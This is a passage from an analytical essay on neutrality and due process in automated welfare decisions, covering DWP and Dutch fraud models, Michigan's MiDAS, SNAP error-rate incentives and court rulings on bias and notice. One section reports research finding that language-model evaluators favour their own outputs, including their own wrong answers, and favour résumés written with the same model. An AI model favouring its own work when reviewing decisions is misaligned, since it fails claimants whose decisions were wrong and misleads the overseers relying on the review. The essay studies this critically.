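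The department is now testing a model that could have much larger effects. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on November 19 that the model would help choose claims for Targeted Case Reviews, which check whether people already on Universal Credit are getting the right amount. As recently as December 2024, a minister told Parliament that the department did not use algorithmic risk scores for this purpose, according to Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024). The department says staff will make all the decisions.

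Being selected for a benefit review can itself be an ordeal. In *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (Disability News Service, 2026), a woman with a history of suicidal thoughts describes what repeated reviews did to her. This is one person's account, but most reviewed claims are correct. *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (National Audit Office, 2025) reports that 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, compared with the 24% that the Department for Work and Pensions had expected.

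If a model raised the share of incorrect claims among those reviewed from 20% to 30%, the department could find just as many incorrect claims with a third fewer reviews. This would spare many people a needless review, but whether it was fair would depend on who still faced one. In October an MP asked for referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic for the department's AI models. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no rates and said that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation".

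### Choosing by harm, checking at random or stopping

An agency can respond to the conflict between criteria by choosing the one that fits the harm a check would cause. It should worry most about false positives if a check means a home visit, but precision might reasonably count for more if it means a day's delay. Amsterdam chose its criterion this way and explained its choice. But an agency with four measures to choose from can usually find one that makes its model look fair, so it should have to commit publicly to a criterion before it sees the results.

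Random selection avoids most of the conflict. If every claim has the same chance of a check, precision in each group equals the group's error rate *p*. Putting PPV = *p* into the formula gives FPR = TPR, and both equal the chance of selection, which is the same for everyone. Selection rates, false positive rates and false negative rates therefore match across groups, and only precision differs. Random checks also produce records that past suspicion has not skewed. The National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts 2025 26* (2026) explains that the DWP already examines samples of claims every year to estimate fraud and error.

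Switching from a model to random selection means more checks on innocent people. If the model finds errors *k* times as often per check as random selection does, random selection needs *k* times as many checks to find the same number of errors. A group is therefore checked less after the switch only if the model flags it at more than *k* times the average rate.

In Rotterdam *k* was about 1.5, and the model flagged both parents and people in financial difficulty at about 1.7 times the average rate, at least in the training data. Random checks would have been better for both groups. The DWP puts *k* at 2.9 for the Advances model, which referred non-UK nationals at no more than 2.27 times the average rate. Random checks that caught as much fraud would have investigated more non-UK nationals. This is the best argument for the Advances model, though the department did not make it. It assumes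 that officials identified fraud correctly and that the department would make the extra checks. If the department kept the number of checks the same and accepted finding less fraud, non-UK nationals would be better off with random selection.

Others, like the Dutch state commission against discrimination, would stop profiling altogether. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts says it is almost impossible to completely prevent discrimination in algorithms, partly because one can establish it only after it has happened. Weerts suggests that governments might do better to prevent fraud in the first place, but finds it hard to say whether they should abandon the algorithms. Much depends on what replaces them. Amsterdam's staff were biased too, so an agency that goes back to officials' hunches may just make the bias harder to measure.

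### Which criterion suits refusals and which suits checks

For refusals, the six-part definition favours equal rates of wrongful denial among people entitled to the benefit. This is the false positive rate, counting refusals instead of flags. The law gives the benefit to each person who meets its conditions, so the fair comparison is between the entitled people in each group. Equal refusal rates would not account for who was entitled. Equal precision covers only people the agency refused, so it doesn't measure how many entitled people the agency paid.

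Equal rates of wrongful denial are not enough, because an agency that wrongly refuses 8% of entitled women and 4% of entitled men could equalise the rates by wrongly refusing more men. The rates can also differ when everyone is held to the same standard. People who work for cash have fewer payslips, so an adjudicator who asks everyone for the same strength of proof will wrongly refuse more of them. Accepting weaker proof from cash workers would close the gap, but it would mean judging the same evidence differently depending on who submitted it. A better remedy is to help them find other evidence, such as a statement from an employer. Until that happens, a gap in wrongful denials is a reason to investigate rather than proof of bias.

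The definition favours equal selection rates for checks among claims with the same relevant record. An agency chooses whom to check before it knows whose claim is wrong, so the choice should depend only on facts that bear on the claim. A mismatch between declared and reported wages is a good reason to check anyone's claim, and two people with the same mismatch should have the same chance of a check, whatever language they speak. The Rotterdam journalists' counterfactual test measures something close to this and works without records of past fraud.

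Officials could reasonably reply that this discards useful information. A fact with no legal bearing on a claim may still predict errors, and ignoring it means either missing some of them or checking more people. On the British figures, even a group the model flags disproportionately often could then face more checks. Accepting these drawbacks is justified when a check can bring investigators into someone's home, but it is harder to defend when the check delays a payment by a day.

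## Having no stake in the outcome

The third requirement of a neutral decision is that whoever makes it has no stake in the result. Courts have long enforced this by disqualifying anyone with an interest and having someone else decide. When software makes the decision, there may be no one else to take over. The biggest stakes in benefit decisions also belong to whole agencies, so replacing an individual official doesn't remove them. For example, the official who decides which claims to check, or which measure of fairness to use, may work for an agency that gains when claims fail.

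### The rule against bias

A decision-maker is actually biased if she has made up her mind before considering the case. Proving this takes strong evidence of what she was thinking, and officials rarely reveal their prejudices. Most challenges therefore concern apparent bias, which courts judge from the perspective of a hypothetical reasonable person.

The wording of the test varies between countries. In *Ebner v Official Trustee in Bankruptcy* (2000), the High Court of Australia asked whether a fair-minded observer might reasonably fear that the judge might not be impartial. Anyone who objects must identify the problem, such as a judge's shares in a bank, and explain how it could lead the judge to decide the case on something other than its merits. In *Porter v Magill* (2001), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, asked whether such an observer would see "a real possibility" of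 bias. Canadian courts ask whether an informed person who had thought the matter through would reasonably apprehend bias. Under all three tests, an adjudicator whose brother owned the warehouse would have to withdraw from the night-shift worker's claim, which lawyers call recusal.

American courts are especially strict about judges' financial interests. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), a village mayor tried people for alcohol offences and received a fee only if he convicted them. The Supreme Court held that this could tempt an average person "not to hold the balance nice, clear and true". The mayor in *Ward v. Village of Monroeville* (1972) earned nothing extra from convictions, but he was responsible for the village's finances, and fines from his court supplied about half its revenue in some years. The Court disqualified him too, and added that a defendant's right to a second trial before a different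 judge did not make the first one fair.

The Court drew a limit in *Marshall v. Jerrico* (1980), when it let a Labor Department office keep the child labour penalties it collected. The official who set the penalties acted more like a prosecutor than a judge, and an employer who objected got a hearing before an independent judge. The penalties also came to less than 1% of the office's budget.

A decision-maker can also be too close to a case because she has already worked on it. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), a Wisconsin medical board investigated a doctor and then planned to hold the hearing on whether to suspend his licence. The Supreme Court allowed this because it presumes that officials are honest and can change their minds when they hear the other side. Under *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), which concerned welfare hearings, a welfare official with some earlier involvement in a case may still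 decide it, but she may not review a decision she helped to make.

Sometimes everyone who could decide has the same interest in the outcome. In *United States v. Will* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled on the pay of federal judges, including its own members, because every federal judge had a stake in the case. This rule of necessity allows someone with a stake to decide when otherwise no one could.

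### Software and the state of mind

These tests fit software badly because they depend on what was, or seemed to be, in a person's mind. Huggins examines the difficulties in *Addressing Disconnection*, a 2021 study of automation in Australian administrative law. An official who refuses a claim on the recommendation of a model trained on skewed data may have no prejudice and no interest in the result, so an observer has no reason to doubt her impartiality. If no official took part, there is no person's state of mind to assess.

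Programmers may have an interest in the outcome, but courts would probably consider them too remote from the decision for that to invalidate it. In *Hot Holdings v Creasy* (2002), a majority of Australia's High Court emphasised that an interest held by people who supplied information for a decision does not necessarily taint it. Huggins expects the same reasoning to apply to the interests of whoever wrote the code.

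A claimant can't establish bias just by showing that an official nearly always follows the computer. The claimant would need evidence that the official had a fixed belief in the computer's superiority, and the claim would probably fail if the official could point to other factors she considered. *Technology and the Courts* (Zalnieriute, 2021) reports that Australian courts have also refused to infer that a judge is biased from raw statistics about past rulings. A judge who refuses almost every appeal may just have heard weak ones. That caution makes less sense for software, because an investigator can run the same file through it again with one fact changed.

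An Australian tax case shows how far the law ties decisions to minds. Mr Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, and asked it to waive the interest. An official typed details into a template, and the computer produced a letter in which the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 as a payout figure "inclusive of" estimated interest. The official sent the letter without checking it. Pintarich borrowed the money and paid. Eight months later, the office told him the letter was a mistake and he still owed interest.

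In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges held that the letter was not a decision. They reasoned that a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and some outward sign of it, and that nobody had reached the conclusion stated in the letter. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal meaning of "decision" has to change as automation spreads. The High Court declined to hear an appeal.

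The case is a problem for anyone challenging software's output, because Australian courts can generally review only decisions. Some scholars warn that agencies could avoid review by automating completely. The risk may be smaller for benefits than for tax penalties, since Australia's social security legislation expressly lets computers make decisions. Kerr's view is still better, because Pintarich could not know what the official was thinking and had good reason to treat a signed letter from the tax office as its answer.

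Even if a claimant proved bias, the usual remedy would be a fresh decision by a different person. As Huggins points out, that remedy doesn't require the agency to fix the system before the next claimant's case.

### Having a point of view

A decision-maker with no stake in the outcome still has a point of view. Scassa (2024), in *A Reasonable Apprehension of AI Bias*, uses a Canadian criminal case, *R v RDS*, to explain why this matters for AI. In 1993 a white police officer in Halifax, Nova Scotia, arrested a Black 15-year-old. The only witnesses were the officer and the boy. The officer testified that the boy had ridden a bicycle into his legs and pushed him. The boy testified that he had only offered to phone the mother of another youth under arrest, and that the officer had told him to shut up and put him in a chokehold.

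Judge Sparks, a Black woman, found that the prosecution had not proved its case and acquitted the boy. She added that police officers "do overreact, particularly when they're dealing with nonwhite groups", and that this officer probably had. Two higher courts in the province ruled that her remarks created a reasonable apprehension of bias.

The Supreme Court of Canada disagreed in 1997, by six votes to three. Four of the six wrote that judges need not be "neutral ciphers" and that knowing about racism in Nova Scotia was part of understanding the case. The other two in the majority found the remarks troubling but not disqualifying. The dissenters wrote that a general opinion about the police does not prove anything about a particular officer.

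The dissenters were right about what counts as proof, but that doesn't show Sparks was biased. She had nothing to gain from an acquittal, and she had weighed both accounts. A judge who assumed that police officers generally tell the truth would also have brought a perspective to the case, and probably nobody would have appealed over it. Scassa argues that people tend to notice a perspective only when it differs from the dominant group's.

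Similarly, a benefits adjudicator who has nursed a parent may see at once why the warehouse worker couldn't leave her father alone overnight. The experience helps her understand the doctor's letter, but it can't replace the letter. A language model also has assumptions from its training about what an honest account sounds like, and having no personal history doesn't make those assumptions neutral. Its neutrality depends on whether contrary evidence in the file can overcome them.

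Scassa also criticises laws on automation that call for human review without saying who the human should be. An agency might monitor its reviewers with software and treat frequent disagreement with the AI as a sign of poor work. Its reviewers would then have a personal reason to agree with the AI, and so a stake in the result.

### What a stake is when software decides

The people who build, buy and run eligibility software can gain from refusals, even though the software itself doesn't collect a fee for each one, and they can design it to favor refusals. The most direct way to do this is through their choice of objective, the quantity that engineers set a system to minimize or maximize.

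Suppose a system estimates the probability *q* that a claimant is not entitled to a benefit. Its designers count each wrongful payment as a cost *W* and each wrongful denial as a cost *D*. Paying the claim then has an expected cost of *qW*, and refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*D*. A system that minimises cost will refuse when

*q* > *D* / (*D* + *W*).

If an AI gives wrongful denials and wrongful payments equal weight, it refuses only people who are probably not entitled. If it gives a wrongful denial a ninth of the weight of a wrongful payment, it refuses anyone with more than a 10% chance of not being entitled. If it gives wrongful denials no weight, it refuses anyone whose entitlement is in any doubt.

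Giving one kind of error more weight than another is not always improper, because the law may treat that error as worse. But the weighting creates a stake in the outcome when it reflects someone's gain. A savings target can create such a stake even if no engineer sees it. The Australian government had budgeted for Robodebt's savings before the scheme began, so any official who admitted that the debts were false would also have created a budget shortfall.

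Vendors have interests of their own. A company that keeps a share of the money it recovers has much the same stake as the mayor in *Tumey*. A flat fee is better, but the company still wants the agency to renew its contract, and it's easier to advertise the overpayments a product caught than to count the families it wrongly excluded. Jennifer Lord, a lawyer who represented people falsely accused of unemployment fraud in Michigan, told States Newsroom (*Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns*, 2026) that vendors were in effect writing regulations with the goal "save us as much money as possible". Trade secrecy can make such a goal hard to detect. Zalnieriute raises this problem about commercial software in courtrooms, where judges may have to consider a score without being able to learn how the program produced it.

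### MiDAS and the money from penalties

Michigan's MiDAS system treated mismatched data as fraud, but it could create the mismatch itself. States Newsroom reports that, like Robodebt, it averaged a person's income instead of looking at individual paychecks. People accused of fraud had ten days to respond. With the 400% penalty, someone who had received $2,000 in benefits could owe $10,000 plus interest.

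The penalties went into a contingent fund run by the unemployment agency. The Detroit Free Press reported that the fund grew from about $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and lawmakers used $10 million of it to help balance the state budget. Some of the money came from people who really had committed fraud. But the agency that accused people also collected the fines, as in Monroeville, with a computer in the mayor's role.

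*Marshall v. Jerrico* would allow an agency to keep penalties if an independent judge decided the disputed cases and the sums were small. In Michigan the sums were large, and a person usually reached an administrative law judge only by appealing. Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, says that even then the hearing meant little because nobody could explain how the system had reached its finding. *Ward* suggests that even a meaningful later hearing would not have made up for the agency's financial stake in the first decision.

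A state review of about 22,000 MiDAS fraud findings found a 93% error rate. People often misquote this figure, the best known about MiDAS, as covering all 40,000 accusations, but the cases outside the review may have differed from those in it. In 2024 the state finalised a $20 million settlement covering 3,000 people it had wrongly accused, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026).

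Poor programming can explain MiDAS's false accusations, so the penalty fund does not prove that anyone designed the system to make them. But MiDAS ran for two years, and an agency that receives money from its mistakes has less reason to look for them.

### Sharing the cost of food assistance

States will soon have a much larger financial stake in SNAP, the American food assistance programme. From October 2027, the start of fiscal year 2028, states with high payment error rates must pay part of the cost of benefits. Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026) sets out what the fiscal year 2025 rates would mean under this rule.

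| Payment error rate | Share of benefits the state pays | Number of states |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 6%** | None | 9 |
| **6% to under 8%** | 5% | 6 |
| **8% to under 10%** | 10% | 16 |
| **10% to about 13.3%** | 15% | 13 |
| **Above about 13.3%** | None until at least fiscal year 2029 | 6, plus Washington, D.C. |

States may use their 2026 error rate for the first bill if it is lower. The last row is a temporary exception that gives the states with the highest error rates more time. ABC News' *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (2026) notes that Alaska, which has the highest rate at over 23%, is among the states that benefit.

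A state's bill jumps when its error rate crosses into a higher band. A state that issues $3 billion a year in benefits and has an error rate of 9.9% owes 10% of those benefits, or $300 million. Another $3 million in errors would push its rate to 10% and its bill to $450 million. Michigan is close to this position. Its rate rose from 9.53% to 9.89% in fiscal year 2025, and McClallen (2026), in *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate*, puts the amount at risk at about $300 million.

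A state gains nothing by shortchanging a household that it has approved, because underpayments count towards the rate, but wrongful refusals do not. The arithmetic of the rate shows how strong the resulting incentive is. Let *B* be all the benefits a state pays and *E* the part paid in error, so that its error rate is *R* = *E*/*B*. A new household applies for a benefit *b*, and on average a share *q* of that payment would be wrong. Approving the household changes the rate to

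(*E* + *qb*) / (*B* + *b*),

which is higher than *R* exactly when *q* is higher than *R*. A state at the national rate of 10.62% could therefore expect to improve its figures by refusing any household whose payment had more than about an 11% chance of being entirely wrong. Some of those households would have an 85% chance of being entitled. In terms of the earlier formula, this amounts to counting a wrongful denial as about an eighth as bad as a wrongful payment. As the state's rate falls towards 6%, the point at which refusal improves the figures falls with it.

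There is no evidence that any state tells its staff to refuse people on this basis, and federal law entitles eligible households to benefits. The pressure is more likely to affect how much proof an agency demands and how long it waits before closing an incomplete application.

Supporters of cost sharing have a reasonable argument too. States used to give their residents benefits paid for entirely with federal money, so they had little reason to be careful. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) counted $10.1 billion in improper SNAP payments in fiscal year 2025, and its secretary, Brooke Rollins, said state accountability was "severely lacking". States will probably check their work more carefully if they share the bill, but cost sharing could have covered wrongful denials as well.

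Federal reviewers already measure errors in SNAP denials separately. According to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*, they found some fault in 45% of denials in 2023. Many of these had only procedural defects, but in 17% of cases the action itself was wrong. No state's share of the benefit bill depends on either number.

A state can have a low payment error rate without wrongly denying many people. South Dakota had the lowest payment error rate in 2025, at about 2.5%, and the lowest rate of faulty denials the year before, at 7.07%, according to USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025). Seven of the nine states with payment error rates below 6% had fewer faulty denials than the national average of 43.81%. Utah was an exception, with faults in 67.15% of its denials. The comparison is rough because the years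 differ and the denial figures include faulty letters, but it suggests that well-run offices make fewer mistakes of both kinds, and that the payment error rate alone isn't enough to tell them from offices that refuse too readily.

### The tools in Michigan and Nevada

Several states are buying AI to bring their rates down. Michigan uses a tool called MiCARA, built on Google's Vertex AI platform, which looks for inconsistencies in a case before staff approve it. In March 2026 David Knezek, the health department's chief operating officer, told state senators that the department had been able to check only a few cases by hand and could now scan all of them. Blake reports that in three months the tool completed 17,500 reviews and found $150,000 in potential errors.

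That is less than $9 a review. If 10% of Michigan's benefits comes to $300 million, the state issues about $3 billion a year. Cutting its error rate from 9.89% to below 6% would then mean preventing more than $116 million in errors annually. The early result is a small start, even if each error would have recurred every month. Michigan has not disclosed how often the tool flags a case that contains no error.

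Nevada has spent about $1 million on a product from the software company SAS. According to SAS's *AI to the rescue* (2024), the product compares a household's reported income and expenses with those of similar households, then estimates the probability that the case contains an overpayment above a set size. Staff use the resulting risk levels to decide which cases to investigate first. SAS says caseworkers identified $130,000 in monthly overpayments in the first two months, and Nevada officials hope the system and another initiative will together bring the state's error rate below 6%. The state says the tool has not caused wrongful denials or delays.

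West Virginia has spent nearly $900,000 on the same product, and Florida has approved $4 million for machine learning. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) describes the systems that states are buying as untested.

These tools could help claimants. Many errors come from unverified housing costs, changes in pay or a caseworker's mistake, as a Nevada official told The Nevada Independent. Finding such an error before the first payment spares a family from repaying money months later. A tool that found a forgotten rent deduction would increase the family's benefit.

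Neutrality here depends on whether an agency uses its tools to search equally hard for errors in both directions. According to SAS, Nevada's product ranks cases by the chance of an overpayment. A check just before approval is similarly limited, because it can't help anyone whom staff have already refused. For example, an agency might approve 8,000 claims, 400 of them wrongly, and refuse 2,000, 340 of them wrongly. Suppose it screens only the approvals, which stops half of the wrongful payments but causes staff to refuse 1% of the 7,600 people they had rightly approved. Wrongful payments would then fall to 200, while wrongful refusals would rise to 416.

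| | Before screening | After screening approvals |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrongful payments** | 400 | 200 |
| **Wrongful denials** | 340 | 416 |
| **Share of approved claims paid wrongly** | 5.0% | 2.6% |

The agency would report that it had nearly halved its error rate, while 76 more people entitled to food assistance would go without it. If it also screened refusals and corrected half of the original mistakes among them, wrongful denials would fall to 246.

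In Michigan, staff remain responsible for every decision, and Knezek has called the tool a massive improvement. But he said it would target the cases "most likely for fraud", although most payment errors are honest mistakes. In a July letter, *Michigan's Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026), the ACLU of Michigan asked the department for the tool's error rates, any analysis of wrongful denials, and documents linking the tool to the 6% threshold. It also asked whether staff can see why the tool flagged a case. A caseworker who sees only the flag, and knows what each overpayment may cost her state, has a strong reason to ask the family for more documents.

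### When one model decides every case

Recusal works because a court or an agency can give the case to someone who doesn't share the conflict. Replacing one copy of a model with another doesn't help, because the second copy would have the same conflict.

Setting the AI tool aside still makes sense when the conflict concerns a single case. Google supplies the tool that Nevada uses in unemployment appeals. If Google dismissed an engineer in Nevada and contested her claim for benefits, it would have money at stake, because American employers generally pay more unemployment tax when their former workers draw benefits. The engineer could fairly object to a recommendation from Google's model. The agency should give her case to a referee who works without the model, and it should keep a list of such conflicts so that claimants don't have to discover them.

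A savings target or an error threshold affects every case an agency decides, so transferring a case within the agency doesn't remove the pressure. A human caseworker there is under the same pressure as the software, and possibly more, because her manager can question her about her approvals. Sending the dispute to an outside tribunal helps only people who appeal.

An agency might invoke the rule of necessity and argue that only the software can handle the volume. This argument fails for a single claim, because the agency has staff who could decide it and necessity requires more than inconvenience. The argument is stronger for all claims at once, as staff shortages during the pandemic showed. But necessity excuses only an interest that nobody can remove. A state can rewrite its vendor's contract or change what its model optimises, so it can't claim that the interests they create are unavoidable.

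### Separate systems for flagging, deciding and reviewing

If the decider can't step aside, an agency can at least divide the work of flagging, deciding and reviewing claims. *Withrow* does not require this of officials, because courts presume they can change their minds. That presumption has less basis for software. A model that flags a claim because it misreads the employer's account as contradicting the worker's may repeat the misreading when it decides the claim and when it reviews the decision.

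Separation helps only if the systems fail on different cases. Suppose a first model wrongly recommends refusing 100 people. A reviewer that catches 80% of such mistakes, whatever their cause, leaves 20 people wrongly refused. If the reviewer makes the same misreading that caused half of the mistakes, it misses those 50 and 10 of the other 50, so 60 people remain wrongly refused.

Buying the second model from a different company may not make it independent of the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were more closely related between models from the same company, but the most accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when different companies had built them.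 An agency that wants a second opinion therefore has to test its two systems on the same claims and count the errors they share.

The programs also need different supervisors. If one manager is responsible for the payment error rate and supervises the flagging, the decisions and the reviews, all three will serve that manager's interest in a low error rate, even if a different program does each.

### Should a model review its own decisions?

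*Goldberg* bars a welfare official from reviewing a decision she helped make, and research on language models suggests that the same rule makes sense for these models. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), models rated summaries of news articles. They tended to score their own summaries above those written by people or other models, even where human judges saw no difference in quality. When the researchers trained a model to recognise its own writing better, its preference for that writing grew.

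Preferring one's own work is not a fault if the work is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, factual and coding questions with checkable answers to test whether models' preference for their own answers was justified. Much of the stronger models' preference was justified, because they were more often right. But when a stronger model answered wrongly, it was especially likely to prefer its own wrong answer. Having the model reason at length before judging reduced this problem.

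This pattern is especially harmful in a benefits appeal, which exists to correct wrong first decisions. A model reviewing its own decisions could be right to uphold most of them and still fail the few claimants whose decisions were wrong. The experiments used summaries and test questions instead of benefit claims, and newer models may do better, so an agency could reasonably ask for evidence from its own files. Until it has that evidence, it should not let a model, or another version of the same model, be the only check on that model's decisions. It is still useful for a model to check its own decision before it goes out, as an adjudicator rereads her own draft.

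The preference can also affect claimants directly. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) simulated recruitment for 24 occupations. Applicants who had used the same model as the employer to write their résumés were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who had written their own. If something similar happens with benefit claims, the warehouse worker's uneven English would count against her, and a claimant who wrote with the same model that assesses the claims would have an advantage unrelated to why either of them quit.

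### Removing the stake

Dividing the work leaves the agency's own interest in place, so it is better to reduce that interest where possible. Penalties can go to the general treasury instead of the agency that imposes them. A vendor's fee can depend on correct decisions, with deductions for wrongful denials. An agency can publish the weight its models give each kind of error, so the public can compare those weights with the law.

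No reform removes the stake completely, because any government that pays benefits saves money by refusing them. This was true long before computers, and it is one reason for independent tribunals and for job security that protects officials from pressure over their approvals. Counting wrongful denials could also go too far, because a state that paid more for each wrongful denial than for each wrongful payment might approve claims it had good reason to doubt.

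For SNAP, Congress could balance the incentive by making each state's share of the bill depend on wrongful denials as well as payment errors. It should use the share of denials that were wrong, 17% nationally in 2023, because the broader rate counts a badly worded letter the same as denying someone who was entitled to help. Reviewers would have to sample enough denials in every state to produce a reliable figure, and estimate how much each wrongly denied household had lost. A state could then no longer improve its figures by turning away a family that probably qualified.

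## A fair hearing and real human review

Better statistics on wrongful denials would help future applicants, but a family that has just lost its food assistance needs the mistake corrected now. The fourth requirement of a neutral decision is that what the claimant says can change it. The warehouse worker knows whether she asked for day shifts, and the agency will learn her side only if someone listens. The hearing rule gives her a chance to be heard, but an agency can take it away without abolishing hearings, for example by sending a letter too vague to answer or using reviewers who always agree with the computer.

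### A hearing before the money stops

The US Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) concerned how New York City ended welfare payments. If a caseworker and a supervisor both concluded that someone no longer qualified, the city sent a letter giving the reasons. The recipient had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the file, and could send a written statement. If that official agreed with the caseworker, payments stopped immediately. The recipient could get a full hearing before an independent state officer only after payments had stopped, with back pay if she won. State rules called for that hearing within ten working days, but it emerged in court that the state did not meet that deadline.

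The Court found nothing wrong with the city's letters, which accompanied a personal meeting with the caseworker. But it objected that recipients could not speak to the official who decided, or question the witnesses against them, before payments stopped. Back pay comes too late for someone who has lost "the very means by which to live while he waits". Many recipients could not write well enough to defend themselves on paper. A written statement also can't respond to the official's doubts as they arise, and neither can an online form with fixed boxes. The warehouse worker might write two pages about her father's illness when the adjudicator doubts only that she asked for day shifts. In conversation she would quickly find that out.

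Justice Black argued in dissent that some people on the welfare rolls were ineligible and a few were dishonest, yet the government would now have to keep paying them until a hearing, and most could never repay the money. He predicted that agencies would protect themselves by investigating applicants more thoroughly before approving anyone, so needy people would wait longer for their first payment. This is a serious objection because those applicants would not be in court to complain. *Goldberg* protects people who already receive a benefit. The Supreme Court has never settled whether first-time applicants have the same right, though many lower courts have held that they do.

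### Weighing what more process is worth

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court refused to extend *Goldberg* to disability insurance. Eldridge, a disabled worker, had told his state agency in a questionnaire that his condition had not improved. The agency collected reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, then wrote to him that it believed his disability had ended and invited further evidence. He replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence. The agency stopped his benefits without hearing him in person.

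The Court held that the process a person is owed depends on three factors:

1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, and how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk;
3. the public interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

The Court ruled against Eldridge on all three factors. It thought most recipients of disability insurance could manage better than people on welfare, because the insurance did not depend on being poor. Doctors could answer the main question in writing, and a representative could see everything in his file. More hearings would cost money that might otherwise go to deserving claimants. He could still have a full hearing later, although the wait was more than a year. Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that the family had meanwhile lost its home to foreclosure and its furniture to creditors, and that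 Eldridge, his wife and their children were sleeping in one bed.

The two sides disagreed about the risk of error. Claimants' supporters noted that 58.6% of appeals to a hearing succeeded. The government answered that these were only 3.3% of all denials. Neither figure is an error rate, because people who appeal probably have better cases than average, and people who don't appeal may also have been wrongly denied. Agencies often don't have the error rate that the Court's second factor requires, which is why Ho and colleagues argue that due process can require an agency to evaluate its own decisions.

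An invented example shows how the weighing works. An agency refuses 100,000 claims a year, and 8% of the refusals are wrongful denials, each costing the claimant $1,500. For $40 a claim, a member of staff could phone each person before the refusal took effect, which would lower the share of wrongful denials to 5%. The agency would spend $4 million and prevent 3,000 wrongful denials, saving claimants $4.5 million. In general, if a safeguard costs *c* per case, lowers the error rate by Δ and each error costs *L*, it is worth having when

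Δ × *L* > *c*.

Here 0.03 × $1,500 is $45, just above the $40 cost. If the calls lowered wrongful denials only to 5.5%, they would save $3.75 million, less than they cost, and fail the test. They would also fail if they led staff to pay 500 ineligible people $1,500 each.

If the $1,500 is unpaid benefit, the agency spends $4 million on calls and then pays another $4.5 million to the claimants those calls help. An agency with a savings target would therefore count an $8.5 million expense, even though the public as a whole, including those claimants, gains $500,000.

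Measuring losses in money also leaves out a good deal. Using an average loss of $1,500 treats someone with savings the same as someone who will be evicted, and back pay does not return a foreclosed house. Adding up the losses ignores who bears them, so a cheap procedure could pass the test even if nearly all its errors fell on people who struggle to use a telephone. Each person who qualifies is legally entitled to the benefit, so a low error rate for the group is not enough. People also resent losing an income without being heard, even if the decision is right. The US Supreme Court wrote that cost alone could not settle the question, but gave no method for weighing cost against losses that have no price.

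### What a notice must contain

A hearing is of little use to someone who doesn't know what to dispute. Two American states learned this after they let software decide how much home care disabled people would receive.

Bradley Ledgerwood, who lives in rural Arkansas and has cerebral palsy, used to get 56 hours of paid care a week, based on a nurse's assessment. When the state replaced nurses' judgment with an algorithm, his hours fell to 32, although his condition had not changed. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations*, by Brown, Richardson and colleagues, describes the lawsuits that followed. In one of them, a federal judge ruled in 2016 that a notice of reduced hours must identify the specific factors behind the cut, including the relevant answers in the person's health assessment and the algorithm's part in the result, but need not explain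 the algorithm's whole design. In Ledgerwood's case, the state courts blocked the algorithm because Arkansas had not mentioned the new method when it consulted the public on its rules. Four days after losing, the state issued an emergency rule to keep using the algorithm, and a court blocked that rule too.

In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), Judge Winmill of the US District Court for the District of Idaho examined a tool that set yearly care budgets for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities. An assessor interviewed each person and ticked boxes on a form, and the software calculated a budget from the answers. For one woman, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living arrangements and made further adjustments. The state built the tool using only 733 of the 3,512 records it started with, because the rest contained errors or gaps. One listed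 a budget of $24 million. The state estimated that the tool gave 10% to 15% of people too little, but it never checked the actual number.

Winmill rejected three versions of the notice. The third contained a box to tick if the assessor had "observed or verified" a change in the person's abilities. An assessor could tick it after hearing from somebody else that a man now dressed himself, and the man would never learn who had said so or be able to contradict them. The judge suggested separate boxes for observing and verifying, with a space to explain how the assessor had verified the change. He applied the federal appeals court's standard that people need enough detail to prepare a defence.

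Taken together, these rulings and *Goldberg* suggest that someone facing an automated finding needs to know:

- what the agency intends to do, when, and how much money is involved;
- which legal condition it thinks she fails, with a definition of any vague term;
- which facts about her led to that view, where each came from, and what has changed since the last decision;
- which of those facts the software used, and how they affected the result;
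- how to see the evidence, including the completed assessment and the instructions for scoring it;
- how and by when to reply, whether payments continue in the meantime, who can change the decision and who can help her.

No court has required all of this in every notice. Winmill did not require Idaho to mention its software, while the Arkansas judge required a reference to the algorithm. The Arkansas rule is better because someone who believes a nurse assessed her needs will argue about the nurse's judgment, when the mistake may be a number that somebody typed into the wrong field.

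The warehouse worker could answer a notice that said "Your employer says you never asked for day shifts; send us any messages, or name anyone who heard you ask, by March 14," but not one that said only "our system found inconsistencies in your claim." Agencies also have a duty to explain a decision after making it, but a notice has to come early enough for the reply to affect the decision.

### Secret manuals and claimants who cannot appeal alone

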